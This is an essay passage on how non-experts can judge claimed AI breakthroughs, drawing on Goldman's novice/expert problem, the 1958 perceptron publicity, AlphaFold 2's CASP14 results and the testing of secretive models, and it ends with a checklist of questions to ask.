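*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to ignore the experts and try to settle the question directly, because experts have so much more training. Most of an expert's argument rests on claims that a novice can't check. But a novice can notice which side answers objections, and an expert who replies to every point probably knows more than one who never does. Goldman warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are, so written exchanges are safer. In the public reviews of capsule networks, for example, one reviewer thought digits were too easy a test, and the inventors had no good results on photographs to offer in reply.

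Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because experts influence one another. Let *H* mean that an approach is a real breakthrough, and let *X* and *Y* mean that a first and a second expert endorse it. Then

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a reader initially gives an approach a 10% chance of being a breakthrough, and each expert endorses 60% of breakthroughs and 20% of duds. One endorsement raises the chance to 25%. If the experts judge independently, a second raises it to 50% and a third to 75%. But if the second expert goes along with the first 80% of the time, whether or not the approach is any good, the second endorsement is equally likely for a breakthrough and a dud, so the chance stays at 25%. A hundred more endorsements of this kind would not change it.

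Goldman points out that experts in the same field often share influences even when they don't copy each other. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence when the expert reached it independently, as one reviewer of the transformer paper did by rebuilding the system.

Qualifications have a similar weakness. According to Goldman, a profession certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. That is a good reason to trust a qualified engineer about a bridge, but a weaker reason to trust a qualified researcher who dismisses an approach because it breaks with those methods.

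Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason to be careful with a company's account of its own AI system, even though drug companies may mostly pay to study drugs that already look good. Critics can have interests too, because they may be competing for the same money, so praise from a rival is stronger evidence than praise from a colleague.

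People outside the field can still go by track records. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't check the calculation today, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how. A new approach can build a record like this in weeks if somebody sets it many problems whose answers are still secret.

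### The perceptron meets the press

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy's research office presented the perceptron to journalists in Washington. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on a $2 million IBM computer. The New York Times reported that in one experiment the program was shown 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field of view, and got the side right 97 times.

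The program had learned something, since guessing would almost never get 97 out of 100 right. But two light sensors, one on each side, could have done the same task without any learning. Olazaran explains that the perceptron judged how alike two images were by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random on either side.

The promises made for the perceptron were much bigger. According to the New York Times, the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later versions were expected to recognise people and translate speech. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

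A determined reader could have found a more careful account by the inventor. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) predicted that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would correctly identify 92% of the shapes it had already seen and 85% of new ones. He wrote that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but gave no scores from them. A public test on squares and circles in random positions would have been much more informative than the public test with left and right. Rosenblatt also warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

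The same article also raises doubts about the claim that the perceptron could teach itself. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* mentions the New York Times headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) reported that the simulated perceptron had shown it could teach itself. But according to Rosenblatt, the basic perceptron gave the same answer to everything if nobody trained it. He had a mathematical proof that a modified type would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes, but the program to simulate it was still running.

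According to the newsletter, a pilot machine was about a year from completion. An archive listing, SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*, dates the machine's press demonstration to 23 June 1960, nearly two years later.

Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain. His criticism of the press is only partly fair, because his own 1958 article opened by announcing that a machine with human qualities was about to be born. The Navy also had reason to welcome the attention. Marshall Yovits, the official responsible for the funding, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep public support.

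A weak demonstration is very little evidence for or against a new approach. Readers in 1958 were right to doubt that perceptrons would soon translate speech, but it was a mistake to conclude that neural networks were worthless.

### AlphaFold 2 and the secret proteins

AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that try to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

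Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the contest they run. Every two years they collect proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to work out, or have worked out but not made public. Entrants receive the amino acid sequences and usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results, and the organisers publish everything.

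The main score runs from 0 to 100. After laying the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible, a program calculates

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within *d* ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the four percentages are 75, 90, 97 and 98, the score is 90. The organisers consider a score above 90 about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

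In 2020, 97 research groups took part in CASP14. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins. Another group beat it on only four. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 points in the assessors' overall ranking, while the runner-up got 90.8. On the hardest proteins, the best scores rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020.

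An outsider didn't need to understand biochemistry to see that DeepMind's result was important. DeepMind could not have looked up the answers or chosen easy proteins, and other people did the scoring. A two-point lead might have come from luck or careful tuning, but not one this large. Outsiders could also compare the result with those from earlier contests.

The organisers were so surprised that they worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the judges, gave AlphaFold 2 a protein whose shape his own team had failed to find in ten years. The team used AlphaFold 2's prediction to make sense of their laboratory data in half an hour.

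Still, an outsider could not have learned from the contest results alone how much people had helped the program. DeepMind had entered the category that allows human help. Jumper and colleagues say the program produced almost all of the predictions by itself, but people stepped in for a few. On one part of a very large protein, its first attempt scored 16.6. After the researchers changed how the program handled the protein, they submitted a prediction that scored 83.3. They later improved the program so that it could score 82.3 on that part without help.

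CASP's announcement, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), was fairly careful about limits. It said that the problem was largely solved for single proteins and that groups of proteins working together came next. AlphaFold 2 was a neural network, so this breakthrough in biology came from an existing approach to AI.

Blind tests are just as useful for exposing failures. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told The Scientist in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that the field had enthusiasms "we would have stayed at for years" without clear evidence that they were duds. The contest can also show when progress slows. CASP says its 2024 results suggest a plateau in some important areas.

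### Strong and weak signals

A signal is strong if it appears much more often in real breakthroughs than in approaches that fail. Nobody has measured this across a full list of approaches, so the following ranking, from strongest to weakest, is a judgement.

| Signal | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|
| Success on a hidden test that other people set and score | A dud can't pass by memorising answers or choosing easy questions |
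| Independent replication | People with no stake in the result are unlikely to repeat the same mistake |
| A correct prediction made in advance | The inventors can't adjust the claim to fit the result |
| Critics who change their minds | They had a reason to resist the evidence |
| Released code or weights | Others can look for faults, though releasing a system doesn't show that it works |
| Fame of the founder | Famous researchers back duds too |
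| A staged demonstration | The developers choose the task and needn't show the failures |
| Money raised | A long shot can be a good investment |
| Amount of press coverage | A hundred articles may repeat one announcement |

Even the strongest signal, success on a hidden test, can mislead if the test is the wrong one. Capsule networks would probably have done very well on a hidden set of handwritten digits. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did well on hidden puzzles, but its brain-inspired design contributed little to that result. ARC Prize could discover this because the model's developers had released the code.

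A prediction is weak evidence unless it is specific enough to be proved wrong. A simple experiment could have disproved Rosenblatt's predictions of 92% and 85%. The prediction that "later perceptrons will translate speech" had no date, so it could never be proved wrong. The wager on the transformer is better in this respect because it has a deadline.

A critic's change of mind counts for most when the critic has examined the evidence and had something to lose. In 2008 CASP's organisers added a category for refining predictions with methods such as simulating the forces between atoms, because they assumed that learning from known proteins could never be accurate enough alone. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote after the 2020 contest that this assumption seemed to be wrong. An academic rival of DeepMind had a similar experience at the 2018 contest, described in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. The rival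 arrived in a melancholy mood, but "tribal reflexes" then gave way to a cooler view of the result.

Investment is a poor guide to whether an approach will work, even when investors are well informed. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money and will otherwise lose it all. That is an excellent bet, because it returns five times the money on average, but it will probably fail. A billion-dollar funding round for world models may therefore only mean that investors think the idea is worth a gamble. Investors also watch each other, so their judgments are rarely independent.

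Press coverage doesn't help outsiders distinguish between approaches either. In 1970 Life magazine wrote about Shakey, a robot that used the rival approach of manipulating symbols by rules. The article quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it. Charles Rosen, who worked on Shakey, told Olazaran that the article contained "much rubbish" but was good in some ways, adding, "We got a lot of notoriety from it!" Researchers who benefit from exaggerated articles have little reason to correct them.

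### Andrew Ng's advice

These signals mostly show whether something works now. In *How to Spot High-Impact Technologies*, AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng suggests a way to judge ideas that don't work well yet. He asks whether an idea can benefit from faster computers, more data and better algorithms, which have all driven progress in AI.

Better algorithms help only if the data contain information that current methods miss. If a person's DNA doesn't contain enough information to predict diabetes, no program can predict it from DNA alone. But people can learn to recognise a new object from a handful of pictures, so those pictures must contain enough information. A better algorithm might learn from them too.

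Ng is frank about his record of predictions. He was right about an early method for turning one sequence of words into another, and right that deep learning would improve with scale and that GPT-3 was setting a new direction. His view that quantum computing would not have a dramatic effect on AI any time soon has held up so far. He was wrong in the mid-2000s, when he expected robots that move around and handle objects to take off sooner than they did. He chose these examples himself, so we can't judge from them how often he is right.

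The advice fits the evidence from past breakthroughs, where improvement with scale was one of the two best signs. Such improvement is a good reason to take an idea seriously even when its results are still poor. Outsiders will find this sign harder to use, because Ng had seen early data on deep learning that most people had not. An inventor's forecast is a poor substitute for such data. Rosenblatt's calculations also showed accuracy approaching 100% as the perceptron grew, but they covered simple tasks such as telling a square from a circle. Readers should therefore look for measurements of a system at several sizes, on a task that is still difficult.

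### When the method is secret

Outsiders increasingly see what a system can do before they learn how it works. OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 gave the number of weights and described the training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and the details of how the company put together the training data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Leading companies also don't release some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't test them.

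OpenAI released o1, for example, four months before DeepSeek described R1, so anyone who waited for a published method before taking reasoning models seriously did so four months late.

Hidden tests still work when the method is secret. CASP's assessors needed only the predicted shapes, not the programs that produced them. Testers with access to a finished model can give it new problems, repeat them to see how reliable it is, and measure how long each answer takes and what it costs. They can also change a problem slightly to see whether the model has memorised a solution. But if they send the problems to a company's own computers, the company may keep a copy, so the next test needs new problems.

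Testers who can only use a finished language model can't tell why it improved. The company may have used ten times the compute or found a method ten times as efficient, and it may also have bought better data. To separate these causes, testers would need to know how much compute went into training, and somebody would have to run an ablation, which here means retraining the model without one of the changes.

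Testers may not know what they are testing, because a product that looks like one model may use search tools, or run the same model many times and pick the best answer. Both can be good ways to solve a problem, but a funder who mistakes either for a new kind of network will support the wrong research.

How quickly competitors catch up can be a clue. Several rivals had reasoning models within six months of o1, which suggests that the improvement came from a method others could reproduce and not from one company's special data. If no rival catches up for years, the reason could be a secret method, unusual data or much more money.

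A company can provide better evidence without revealing how to build its system. It could let an independent tester see the training records in confidence and choose one ablation for the company to run. The tester would then publish the size of the gain and whether the credited idea caused it. A funder or a large customer could reasonably ask for this before spending a lot of money.

### Questions to ask about a breakthrough

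Few research groups will answer all of these questions when they first announce a new approach. A missing answer is usually a reason to wait, but outsiders have more reason to doubt the claim if the group refuses to give one.

1. What did the system do without human help, and what do its makers only expect it to do later?
2. Who chose the test, and could the developers have seen the answers beforehand?
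3. How well does the best existing method do on the same test, with similar compute and equally careful tuning?
4. Has anyone with no stake in the result repeated it?
5. Does the method keep improving with more compute or data, and has anyone measured this on a difficult task?
6. Which experiment shows that the new idea caused the improvement?
7. What result, by what date, would convince the developers that they were wrong?
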